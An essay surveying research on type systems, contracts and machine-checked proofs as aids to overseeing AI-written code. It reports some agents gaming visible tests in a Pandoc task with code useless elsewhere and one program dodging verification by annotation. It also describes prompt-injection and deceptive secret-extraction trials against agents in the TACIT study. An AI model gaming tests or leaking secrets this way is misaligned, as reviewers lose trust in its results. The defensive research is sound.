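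*How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment, which planted the mistakes in the type declarations. One kind of mistake swapped the types of two inputs, and another replaced a type with the type of all values, similar to Python's `object`. The researchers started with ten programs in Typed Racket, a gradually typed language, and obtained 294 mutants (copies with one small deliberate change) whose mistakes affected the running program. They sampled 100 mixtures of typed and untyped components for each mutant, which gave 29,400 scenarios.

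| Run-time checks | Information followed | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | blame | nearly 90% |
| Transient | blame | nearly 70% |
| none (Erasure) | stack trace | just under 65% |
| Transient | stack trace | slightly fewer than with Erasure |
| Natural | stack trace | about 45% |

A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when a program fails. It is least useful with Natural checks, which stop the program as soon as a wrong value crosses the border. The trace then usually lists only the code that called the library, and the mistake is elsewhere. With Erasure, the program keeps running, and by the time it fails, the trace may include the component that conflicts with the declaration. A check that stops a program without reporting the reason can therefore make the cause harder to find.

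The design slightly favours Natural checking, because the researchers kept only mistakes that it detects. Under Erasure, the program finished without any error in about 1,200 scenarios, or 4%, probably with wrong results. Lazarek and colleagues recommend erasing types in released software, because Natural checks are slow, and switching to Natural blame to track down a known problem, though TypeScript and mypy don't offer that mode.

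The researchers note that people don't debug like this, since they guess and take shortcuts. An agent could follow the procedure more faithfully, because it can add types to one component after another without getting bored. But the simulated programmer had correct types ready for every component, whereas an agent would have to work them out. The simulated programmer also never loosened the declaration to make the error disappear.

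### Type hints that nothing enforces

Erasure also creates a security risk. *Typed and Confused* (Troppmann, Fass and Staicu, 2024), a study from the German research centre CISPA, analysed 30,000 open-source repositories to see whether type hints affect how often programmers write explicit run-time checks. The researchers suspected that hints mislead programmers into thinking that the language enforces them. Many of the projects used types, but usually in only a small part of their code, so values enter typed code from untyped code at many points. Programmers have to write any checks at those points by hand.

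A made-up example shows what can go wrong:

```typescript
function openReport(name: string) {
  if (name.includes("..")) throw new Error("not allowed");
  return readFile("reports/" + name);
}

openReport(JSON.parse(body).name);
```

The function rejects names containing "..", which would let a visitor reach files outside the reports folder. But JSON.parse, which decodes the visitor's data, returns a value of type any. An attacker can exploit this through what security researchers call type confusion, by sending a list whose only item is "../passwords". On text, "includes" searches for a fragment, but on a list it looks for an item that is exactly "..", so the attacker's list passes the check. JavaScript then converts the list to text and opens "reports/../passwords".

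Troppmann and colleagues examined a small number of the repositories by hand and confirmed that remote attackers can cause type confusion in real projects. Their statistical evidence, which is more tentative, suggests that type hints may have a harmful effect on explicit checks when a parameter has a primitive type, such as text or a number. But programmers might also omit a check for a good reason, such as when every caller is typed and the type checker has already examined the call.

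The flaw in openReport is hard for someone supervising agents to spot because the function has a declared type and a security check, and a reviewer who trusts the signature has no reason to object to either. The code is missing a line, where outside data enters the program, to test whether the name is text. Eiffel's contracts are safer in this respect because the program can evaluate them as it runs, provided the team leaves the checks on.

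### What makes refinement types hard to write

Refinement types take more work to write, since Liquid Haskell must prove that the conditions hold for every input. That work doesn't necessarily come from the number of annotations. *Gradual Liquid Type Inference* describes the verification of a standard list module of 56 functions, of which only 13 needed a hand-written refinement type. The other 43 kept default types with a condition that is always true.

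Getting the proofs accepted is harder. *LWeb* (2019) reports that unpredictable checking time was the main disadvantage of using Liquid Haskell for a large proof about the security of web applications. For example, joining two conditions with a comma instead of Haskell's "and" operator made the intermediate code that Liquid Haskell analyses grow exponentially, although both meant the same thing where LWeb used them. Liquid Haskell also lacked tactics, the commands with which proof assistants automate routine steps, so the same laws had to be invoked repeatedly by hand. *Liquid Amortization* (2024) likewise reports that complex proofs can need a lot of code for simple steps.

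*Refinement-Types Driven Development* uses the plainest possible style of Haskell in its code because Liquid Haskell doesn't support many of the language's standard features. Its largest example took three minutes to check, although the solver needed only 11 seconds for the logical questions. All of these reports come from people who finished their proofs, and programmers who give up rarely publish, so the obstacles are probably worse for an ordinary user.

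Catarina Gamboa and colleagues have collected the experiences of people who use Liquid Haskell, and have designed LiquidJava, a version of refinement types for Java, with usability as the aim. *Can Advanced Type Systems Be Usable?* (2020) tested Obsidian, a blockchain language whose type system tracks who owns an asset, so that a program cannot lose or duplicate one by accident. The participants knew object-oriented programming but not ownership types. In a session of less than a day, 60% of those using Obsidian fixed a given vulnerability with ownership, which is respectable for beginners but means that 40% did not, even with the right tool. The trial can't isolate the effect of the types, because Obsidian differs in many other ways from Solidity, the language the researchers compared it with.

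Agents remove some of these obstacles. An agent can wait three minutes for a result, try both ways of joining two conditions and write out repetitive proof steps, which nobody has to read once the checker accepts them. People still have to read the refinement types, and the agent's extra work doesn't make those easier to understand.

### How much is left to read

The EiffelBase figures give a rough estimate of how much software a reviewer could cover by reading contracts instead of code. If every token takes equally long to read, then in the time needed to read one program in full, the reviewer could read the ordinary contracts of five programs of the same size (1/0.20) or the strong contracts of about two (1/0.46). The strong contracts exposed twice as many faults, but reading them would cut the reviewer's coverage by more than half.

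Both figures are far from the 25 lines of specification for 5,000 lines of code in the advocates' illustration. Functions that do a lot of work to meet a simple requirement, such as those in a compression library, should need less specification per line of code. EiffelBase consists largely of short functions, for which an exact contract can be nearly as long as the body. Some of its contract text also defines shared concepts such as "sequence", which a reviewer needs to learn only once.

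Assuming equal time per token probably underestimates how long strong contracts take to check. To check the one for merge_right, a reader has to know what "front" and "tail" return and confirm that the second should start at index + 1. An off-by-one error there would be as easy to overlook as the same error in the code. But the reader also learns what the function does, which the two simpler clauses of the ordinary contract don't specify. Polikarpova and colleagues measured the effort of writing these contracts, but not how long other people took to understand them or how often they noticed a wrong one.

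If agents write the contracts, a team could have strong contracts everywhere, test the code automatically against all of them, and ask people to read only those on the functions where a fault would do the most harm. The unread contracts would still catch careless mistakes, as they did in EiffelBase. But if the agent has misunderstood the task, it may write the same misunderstanding into both the contract and the code, and the tests will pass.

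## Experiments with language models writing typed and untyped code

Language models make some comparisons between programming languages far easier to run. A model can write the same program 20 times in each of 13 languages for less than $200, which would be impractical to ask of a programmer. Most of the experiments so far measure whether types help a model write working code. That is separate from whether types help a person supervise the model, though a reviewer doesn't have to find the faults that a checker has already caught.

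### Blocking type errors as the model writes

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a system that stops a model from writing type errors in the first place. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Type-constrained decoding adds a check to each step:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
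2. The system draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
3. A checker tests whether the code so far, with this token added, could still become a well-typed program.
4. If it could, the system keeps the token. If not, it sets that token's probability to zero and draws again.
5. The system lets the model stop only when the program is complete and well typed.

Let L be the set of well-typed programs. Its prefix language Lᵖ contains every text s that some continuation s′ turns into a member of L:

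Lᵖ = {s : s followed by s′ is in L, for some s′}.

Step 3 keeps the text inside Lᵖ, and step 5 ensures that a finished program is in L. An ordinary type checker can't carry out step 3 because it checks only whole programs. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a prefix automaton, a machine that reads code one character at a time and records which variables exist, what types they have and what type the current position requires. They designed it so that every reachable state leads to at least one complete, well-typed program.

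One of their examples is a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number. The model has written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function parseInt takes text, but num is a number. Without constraints, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with ", 10)", which does not compile. The automaton rejects that continuation and searches for operations that turn a number into text. Every number has a toString method that returns text, so the automaton allows ".toString()", and CodeLlama generates it.

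The search could go on forever, because some operations produce ever more complicated types. To prevent this, the system skips the most complicated ones, so it sometimes rejects code that a compiler would accept. It accepts partial code only when it has found a way to complete it with valid types.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on TypeScript versions of two sets of short exercises, HumanEval (159 tasks) and MBPP (384). The models wrote functions from a description or translated them from Python. Constrained decoding cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% for functions written from a description and 5.0% for translations. For example, the HumanEval score of Google's Gemma 2 27B for writing from a description rose from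 69.5% to 71.2%.

The system covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers applied it only to programs that had failed to compile without it. Those programs got a second attempt, but the researchers didn't compare this with a second attempt without constraints, so part of the improvement may come from trying again.

An easier method, and the one agents use in practice, is to run the compiler and show the model the failed program with the error message. In the same study, a single unconstrained attempt at this produced a program that compiled in 67% of cases on HumanEval and 53% on MBPP, averaged over the six models. That is not far behind constrained decoding, although strong models were often repairing the programs of weak ones. Constrained decoding also requires the model's full list of probabilities, which most commercial providers do not release.

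### What the 94% figure counts

This study also found that about 94% of the compile errors in model-written code are type errors, a figure that advocates of typed languages often repeat. The other 6% are syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. The high share of type errors is not very surprising, because almost any error the compiler reports in a syntactically correct TypeScript program counts as a type error, including a misspelled variable name.

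The denominator is compile errors, and most faulty programs compile. When the six models wrote functions from a description, about 2,540 of their programs failed, either in the compiler or in the tests. Only 540 of these, or 21%, failed to compile. If 94% of those had type errors, the share of all failing programs with a type error was about

0.94 × 0.21 ≈ 0.20.

This explains why removing most compile errors raised test scores so little. A program that compiles must also be correct to pass its tests. Constrained decoding made 26 more of Gemma 2 27B's 1,020 programs compile. Of those, 17 passed, which is a good rate of recovery but only 1.7% of all the programs.

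The share of failing programs that do not compile depends heavily on the task. When the models translated working Python into TypeScript, it was 56%. The Python version already supplies the logic, so more of the possible errors are in the types. Type checking might therefore help more when agents move old code into a typed language than when they write new features.

Some type errors are not bugs. JavaScript's parseInt automatically converts a number to text, so the code that CodeLlama first chose would have worked in plain JavaScript. In another example, the compiler wrongly infers that a list can never hold anything, and an extra annotation removes the error without changing what the program does.

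In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) collected 86,726 faulty programs that seven models wrote in C, C++, Java and Rust for programming-contest problems. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 crashed or raised an error when run. The researchers used a model to sort the errors by cause. On compile errors, its labels exactly matched those of human experts in 84% to 91% of a test sample, depending on the language.

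With plain prompts, mismatched types made up 20% of compile errors in C++, 22% in C and 43% in both Java and Rust, or a third overall. In C++, 57% of compile errors came from forgetting to include a library. Rust had by far the most compile errors, partly because its rules are stricter, and 17% of them came from code that broke the borrow checker's rules.

The count also doesn't measure what share of all faults a compiler catches, because the researchers left out programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. Most of the models are also small or old by now. The newest, GPT-oss 120B, produced 102 compile errors in C++, while Qwen2.5 14B produced 2,486. If compile errors become rare in first drafts, a checker will have less to remove, and the faults left for people will mostly be in code that compiles.

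### Letting the model read the compiler's messages

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured the effect of compiler access alone. They gave 16 models, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, 699 tasks to solve in C. In one condition, each model had a single attempt per task and no compiler. In the other, it had up to five attempts per task and received the compiler's error message after each failure.

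The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3, the largest model, went from 92.0% to 99.9%. Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters gained the most, going from 18.0% to 97.4%. Most of the improvement came in the first three attempts.

The researchers checked by hand whether the programs for three tasks also did the right thing, with 48 programs in each condition. Incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, while correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the improvement consisted of programs that now ran but lacked something essential. With so few tasks, the small rise in correct programs could be due to chance.

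The loop ends as soon as the code compiles, even if the code is an empty C program. Nogueira and colleagues' results show a similar gap between compiling and working correctly. After feedback, programs with an error that one local edit can fix, such as a missing import, passed all their tests in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 7.8% for programs with mismatched types. Fixing a mismatch often requires working out how the rest of the program uses the value, but a model can remove the error message without doing so.

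A compiler can also report more errors when the types are more precise. A function that averages a list of ages will accept −5 if its input is a list of integers. In Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic's *TypePilot* (2025), a model writes a Scala program, a second copy of the model lists the program's weaknesses, and a third rewrites the program to remove them using Scala's types. In the ages example, the rewritten program defines a type that holds only values from 0 to 120, so any other value must be handled before it reaches the function.

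Sternfeld and colleagues tried this with three coding models on five tasks where an attacker might insert commands into a web page, a link or a system command. Of the 15 ordinary programs, one resisted the attack. When asked only for safe code that used the type system, the models wrote six programs that resisted fully and three that resisted partly. With the three-step method, they wrote 14 that resisted fully and one that resisted partly.

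The researchers graded the programs by hand. The comparison does not isolate the effect of types, because the three-step method also includes a separate search for weaknesses. A fair control would run that search and then ask for a rewrite without mentioning types. Even so, making a fix in the types helps oversight because a reviewer can see it in the signature.

None of the models could reliably write programs for Stainless, a verifier for a subset of Scala. They made syntax errors and used Scala features that Stainless does not support. One program avoided verification entirely with an annotation. These models are older, and agents have since become much better at writing verified code.

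### A small Git in 13 languages

In March 2026, Endoh tested whether an AI agent does better in typed languages, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding agent, to build a much simplified version of Git, the tool that programmers use to track changes to code. Endoh gave the agent a written specification and a test script and told it to make the tests pass. The agent built four commands first and then added four more.

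Endoh used 13 languages in 15 set-ups, because Python and Ruby each appeared both with and without a type checker. Each set-up had 20 trials of two stages, for a total of 600 runs. The table gives averages for both stages together.

| Set-up | Types checked before running | Cost | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | no | $0.36 | 73 s | 219 |
| Ruby with Steep | yes | $0.84 | 187 s | 304 |
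| Python | no | $0.38 | 75 s | 235 |
| Python with mypy | yes | $0.57 | 125 s | 326 |
| JavaScript | no | $0.39 | 81 s | 248 |
| TypeScript | yes | $0.62 | 133 s | 310 |
| Go | yes | $0.50 | 102 s | 324 |
| Rust | yes | $0.54 | 114 s | 303 |
| Perl | no | $0.55 | 130 s | 315 |
| Scheme | no | $0.60 | 131 s | 310 |

Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the cheapest and fastest. But Perl and Scheme, which are also untyped, cost more than Go, so the advantage may belong to three very popular languages rather than untyped languages in general. The comparisons within one language are the most informative. Adding mypy to Python raised the cost by half, and adding Steep to Ruby more than doubled it. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and discloses the possible bias, suggests that models have seen less code written for Steep.

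Mypy added 19 cents to the cost of a program of about 300 lines. At $60 an hour, that pays for 11 seconds of a reviewer's time, so mypy would be worth its price if its annotations saved the reviewer at least 11 seconds. Endoh objects to the longer wait, which matters to a programmer who gives an agent one small job after another, but much less to someone who leaves agents to work for hours and then checks the result.

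Nearly every run passed. Two of the three failures were in Rust and one was in Haskell, both strict typed languages, which Endoh says may be a coincidence. A re-examination later in 2026 traced the Rust failures to the benchmark. One test looked for the finished program in a location that had none. An agent working in Go then linked that location to its own program, so after that the test ran the Go program whatever language the agent under test had used. When the Rust agents' own programs were tested, they passed everything. Endoh had thought one Rust agent was hallucinating when it complained that the tests were wrong, but the agent may have been right.

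### Larger tasks and hidden tests

The same re-examination included two much larger tasks, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did in many languages. One was to write a decoder for the Zstandard compression format from its published specification, without seeing the tests. The other was to reproduce Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, with some tests supplied and others held back for scoring.

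Predictions written beforehand gave a 95% chance that untyped languages would show no general advantage, and a 60% chance that typed languages would do somewhat better at the model's highest effort setting. The first prediction held up. Untyped languages did slightly better on the decoder at medium effort, but at the highest effort a couple of typed languages were at the top and neither group was clearly ahead. The second prediction looked wrong, though two tasks are too few to settle it. Popular languages tended to do better than obscure ones, whether typed or not.

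The Pandoc programs also had faults that their scores did not reflect. A quick search found memory errors in every C version and all but one of the C++ versions. Most other languages largely prevent such errors. The hidden tests compared outputs on ordinary documents, so a program could contain these errors and still score well.

Endoh's benchmark is even less likely to show what types add. An agent that can run the tests works until they pass, so any help from types can appear only as a difference in cost. When all 40 runs in a language pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, and the results would not show the effect of a checker that halved it. The programs are also short and self-contained. Static types helped people most when they worked with unfamiliar code written by someone else, but an agent that has just written 300 lines still has all of them in its context.

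The main limitation of these experiments is that nobody reviewed the code. A benchmark for oversight would have to give people programs that had already passed their tests, and record what they found and how long it took. Tests that the agent can see are a poor substitute for human review. In the Pandoc task, before the agents learned that some tests were hidden, several got a perfect score on the visible ones with code that was useless on anything else.

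### A change of model at one company

Field data might avoid these problems, because real projects are large and people do read the code. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) followed one software project at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. A developer worked with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for 28 days, then spent the next 28 using GLM-5.1 and 5.2, open-weight models that the company ran in compressed form on its own hardware.

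The share of commits that repaired something rose sharply, and it rose more in Python than in TypeScript:

| Main language of the commit | With Claude Opus | With GLM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 21.6 points |
| Python | 46 of 95 (48.4%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) | 38.4 points |

Peng and colleagues suggest that TypeScript's compiler exposed many of the weaker model's mistakes while the agent was still working, so fewer of them needed separate repairs. If they are right, types matter more when the model is weaker, which would be useful for teams that rely on cheap models to know.

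The evidence is thin, however. If every commit were independent, the 17-point gap between the two increases would have a 95% interval from about −4 to 37. Under the same assumption, comparing odds instead of percentages makes the gap just significant by the usual test (p ≈ 0.02). Both calculations understate the uncertainty because the commits were not independent. In the second period, 70% of them belonged to runs of three or more repairs in a row.

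The study's design is a bigger problem than its arithmetic. The only developer was the first author, who knew what the study was about. A commit counted as a repair if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "issue". The model, the agent software and the hosting changed at once. The languages also had different uses in the project, with TypeScript running the web pages and Python running the servers.

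The most serious problem with the comparison is that the Python code was typed too. The company's checks ran mypy on it before developers could upload their changes. One of the study's examples of a defect is a missing annotation that mypy required, so a type checker can increase the number of repairs as well as reduce it. The case therefore compares two typed parts of a project and provides little evidence about untyped code.

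Its breakdown of the repairs is more useful. With GLM, 20 of 275 repairs were for syntax or type errors, and 196 were for logic errors. These figures exclude errors that the agent fixed before committing. Most of the faults that reached the project's history, after linting, type checking and tests, were ones that ordinary types don't rule out.

### Types that limit what an agent's code can do

All of these experiments use types to make code more likely to be correct. Types can also limit what code is able to do, whether or not it is correct. An agent with access to a company's files might leak a password because it misunderstood its task, or because a document contained hidden instructions (a prompt injection attack).

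In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent acts by writing short Scala programs, which a compiler checks before they run. A capability in these programs is a value, such as a writable file or a network connection, that permits an effect the code couldn't otherwise produce. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, records in each function's type which capabilities the function uses.

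Secret data arrives in a wrapper called Classified. The agent can process the contents only by handing the wrapper a pure function, one that uses no capabilities. Suppose log is a file that the agent may write to:

```scala
val key: Classified[String] = readClassified("key.txt")

key.map(k => k.length)                    // accepted
key.map(k => { log.write(k); k.length })  // rejected
```

The first function only measures the key, and the result stays inside a wrapper. The second copies the key to a file. Its type, String ->{log} Int, shows that it uses log. The compiler rejects the second function because the wrapper accepts only functions of type String -> Int. If the agent prints the wrapped value, it sees a row of asterisks.

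Ordinary Scala has features that could defeat this, such as unchecked casts, so the researchers compile the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids them. A person then has to review the capabilities and tools that the agent receives, but not the code it writes. The shared library has about 1,000 lines, and the tool descriptions for one customer-service domain add a few hundred more. The trusted base also includes the Scala compiler, the software that runs the code and any second model allowed to read secrets.

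The researchers tested the system, which they call TACIT, by giving an agent a project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 legitimate tasks with 10 injection attacks and added 11 direct or deceptive requests for the secrets. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything in 131 trials with the wrapper, but without it Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11.

Even without types, Sonnet resisted all 120 injections and every outright request for secrets, so the protection helped that model only against deceptive requests. An attacker can make far more than 131 attempts, so the case for the method rests mainly on how it works. The agents also stayed useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of its legitimate tasks with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, though time limits and pauses to warn the user may explain part of that gap. When the researchers tested the system on AgentDojo,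 an established set of injection attacks, one attack succeeded.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, goes further and lets the model write parts of the program that controls the agent. The programmer leaves a typed hole in the code, written `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the type of the required result. When the program reaches the hole, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding code. If the check fails, none of it runs, and the model receives the error messages and tries again.

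In one example, a balance is 100 and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes code that subtracts 50 but returns a sentence instead of a number. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance is still 100. In a language that checks types only as the code runs, the subtraction would already have happened when the error appeared.

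About 400 prepared cases, some with valid code and some with typical mistakes, all behaved as intended. The researchers then tried LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote, and the agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the checks did not reduce accuracy, but they did not test the agent without the checks on these questions.

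The table compares agents that call their tools in the ordinary way with agents that write typed Scala. It shows the share of tasks each kind of agent solved on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues.

| System and tasks | Model | Ordinary tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, τ²-bench airline | GPT-OSS 120B | 43.8% | 45.2% |
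| TACIT, τ²-bench airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| TACIT, τ²-bench airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| TACIT, τ²-bench retail | GPT-OSS 120B | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| TACIT, τ²-bench retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| TACIT, τ²-bench retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| TACIT, SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| LACUNA, τ²-bench, four domains | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
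| LACUNA, τ²-bench, four domains | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

With TACIT, typed code made little difference, and the agent solved only five fewer of the 300 tasks on SWE-bench Lite. With LACUNA, DeepSeek solved about 55 fewer of the 392 tasks, a loss too large to be due to chance, although Zhao and colleagues describe the result as on par with the ordinary agent. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code in the retail conversations, whereas with TACIT no more than 8% of programs needed another attempt. The two studies used different models and settings, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from LACUNA's more ambitious design.

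Neither system is designed to ensure that code is correct. Odersky and colleagues list correctness among their non-goals, along with preventing leaks through timing and controlling the behaviour of outside programs that the agent is allowed to start. In the balance example, LACUNA would accept code that added 50 instead of subtracting it. Someone who reads only the list of capabilities can tell that the agent could not send the account data anywhere, but not whether the balance is right.

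## Agents that write code together with machine-checked proofs

A type checker accepts code that adds 50 to a balance when it should subtract 50. A full contract rules out this error if somebody proves that the code meets the contract. Writing the proof used to take the most work, but agents can now write it along with the code, and a verifier checks the proof.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a model works from a request in ordinary language and nobody proves anything. A vericoding task starts from a formal specification. One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits with the lowest digit first. In Lean, the specification ends with this theorem:

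```lean
theorem add_spec (v1 v2 : List Int)
    (h1 : valid_bitstr v1) (h2 : valid_bitstr v2) :
    valid_bitstr (add v1 v2) ∧
    str2int (add v1 v2) = str2int v1 + str2int v2
```

The condition valid_bitstr means that a list contains only 0s and 1s, and str2int converts the list to a number. The model has to write the body of "add", including the carrying, and then prove the theorem. For 1 + 1, the function can return either [0, 1] or [0, 1, 0], because the specification fixes the number but not the length of the list.

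### Single functions

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models thousands of such tasks in three languages. The models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

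People usually quote the figures in the last column, though no single model came close to them. Dafny was probably easiest because its solver finds much of the proof and its integers have no size limit. Verus also uses a solver, but its programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, so the model must also prove that arithmetic doesn't overflow. In Lean, the model has to write out the proof, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models' Lean training was mostly on mathematics.

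The researchers also read a sample of the successful solutions. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an earlier model had mistranslated from another language. Roughly a quarter of the successes were therefore valid proofs of something other than what the task's author intended.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, the model receives the code and its contracts and adds only the hints the solver needs. The best result was 68% in June 2024, and one model in the vericoding study reached 89%. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7%, but the same system scored only 28.0% when it had to write and verify solutions to hard competition problems.

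CLEVER, a set of 161 short problems in Lean, also tests whether a model can write the specification. The model receives an English description and has to do four things:

1. Write a formal specification.
2. Prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person.
3. Write the function.
4. Prove that the function meets the reference specification.

In the original tests, the best systems completed all four steps for one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) later tested three agents on the problems. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, completed 59.

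Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. A common mistake was to write "and" instead of "if … then". For example, a specification might require that "for every position i, i is inside the list and item i is positive". This is false for every list, because some positions always lie outside it, so no function can meet the specification.

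The descriptions of another 13 problems could reasonably be read in more than one way. If the agent chose a different reading from the reference, it failed step 2 regardless of the quality of its work.

Sosso and colleagues therefore also counted a specification as valid if it was a defensible reading of the English. By that standard, Claude wrote valid specifications for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%). It wrote programs and proved them correct against its own valid specifications for 151 of the 157 problems that were possible (96.2%). An earlier version of the study, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, reported 98.1% for this last figure. Validity is a less rigorous test than a machine-checked proof, because the agents judged it themselves and the researchers then inspected their reasoning.

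The flawed reference specifications are the more useful result for oversight. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of them, so a successful proof is weak evidence that the specification is right, especially when the mistake makes the specification easier to meet. Comparing two separately written specifications exposed far more of the errors.

Writing proofs is no longer much of an obstacle for problems of this size. *VeriContest* (2026) collected about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with Verus specifications. In May, the strongest of ten models wrote correct code from the description for 97.5% of the problems, but when given the specification and the code, it proved that the code met the specification for only 13.8%. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had completed the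 proofs for all the problems. They translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

Part of the improvement comes from feedback. In May each model submitted a single proof, whereas the agents in October could submit up to 40 and read Lean's errors in between. The switch to Lean probably mattered less. Working in Verus with up to ten attempts per problem, Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, though it may have seen the published answers in training. Newer models matter too. In a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

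Serbanuta and colleagues make the verifier they tested, but Lean's kernel checked every proof, so readers don't have to take their word that the proofs are valid. Readers still have to trust that the specifications were restated correctly. The benchmark's test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 specifications. An agent reviewed most of the others, but it checked only a sample from two of the groups, which left 138 unreviewed.

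*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with this one. Their system, built on Claude Fable 5, proved or refuted all 189 tasks in VERINA, another Lean benchmark. They then had agents write new statements about Rust programs, using the same translation tool as Serbanuta and colleagues, and the system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It did best on statements about edge cases (84.1%) and worst on explicit contracts (31.0%).

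The 30-minute limit doesn't easily explain the gap, since nine in ten of the VeriContest proofs took under nine minutes. The difference may instead come from the statements. Experts had reviewed VeriContest's specifications, and the benchmark included a proof that the code met each one. Agents wrote the new statements, and some of the 943 that the system neither proved nor refuted may be false.

### Whole repositories

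Real software consists of many functions that rely on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 43 real repositories, including blockchain protocols, parsers and distributed systems. The agent receives the data types, the function signatures and 2,705 specifications checked by people. It has to write the functions and prove every specification within 90 minutes.

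GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, finished 27 of the 43 repositories (63%). Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight and Claude Sonnet 5 finished two. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, a figure that alone would make it seem closer to a complete solution than it was.

Some simple arithmetic shows why it is not. The average repository has 63 specifications. If the agent proved each one independently with probability 0.873, its chance of proving all of them would be

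0.873⁶³ ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. Even at 99% per specification, the chance would be only 53%. Since GPT-5.5 finished well over half the repositories, its failures must be concentrated in the others. Nine of the 16 repositories it left unfinished had more than ten specifications still to prove.

Ye and colleagues trace these clusters to missing invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout the system and that many proofs depend on. For example, a bank's code might have functions for deposits, withdrawals and transfers, and several specifications might require the accounts to add up to the bank's total. An agent that works on each specification alone gets stuck on all of them, but if it first proves that every operation keeps this true, it can use that fact in every proof.

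The finished repositories fit this explanation. Across all models and settings, specifications shared at least one lemma (a supporting theorem) in 80 of the 82 complete solutions. In the other runs, specifications that needed no lemma passed 84% of the time, compared with 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more.

The agents also settled on their code early and rarely revised it. Within half an hour, GPT-5.5 typically had its final 65 lines of implementation and 883 lines of proof. After that, only the proof grew, to 1,077 lines. Choosing code with the proof in mind helped. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original code. The simpler versions were correct but less efficient, and no specification covered speed.

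These results probably understate what agents can do by now, because the models are no longer the newest and some were still writing proofs when time ran out. Proving theorems about existing repositories has become much easier. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that several agents proved all 100 tasks in a subset of VeriSoftBench, which takes its tasks from real Lean projects. The best score was 96 under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may depend on. The agents received the code and the surrounding project, and each task was a single theorem.

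The supplied context matters because, on a new project, nobody has written the relevant lemmas yet. *SeVerus* (2026) criticises a similar benchmark, VeruSAGE-Bench, for in effect assuming that the agent already knows which lemmas are relevant.

| Study | The agent receives | The agent writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | specification | code and proof | 67.5% in Dafny, for one model |
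| Sosso and colleagues | English description | specification, code and proof | 96.2% of the possible problems |
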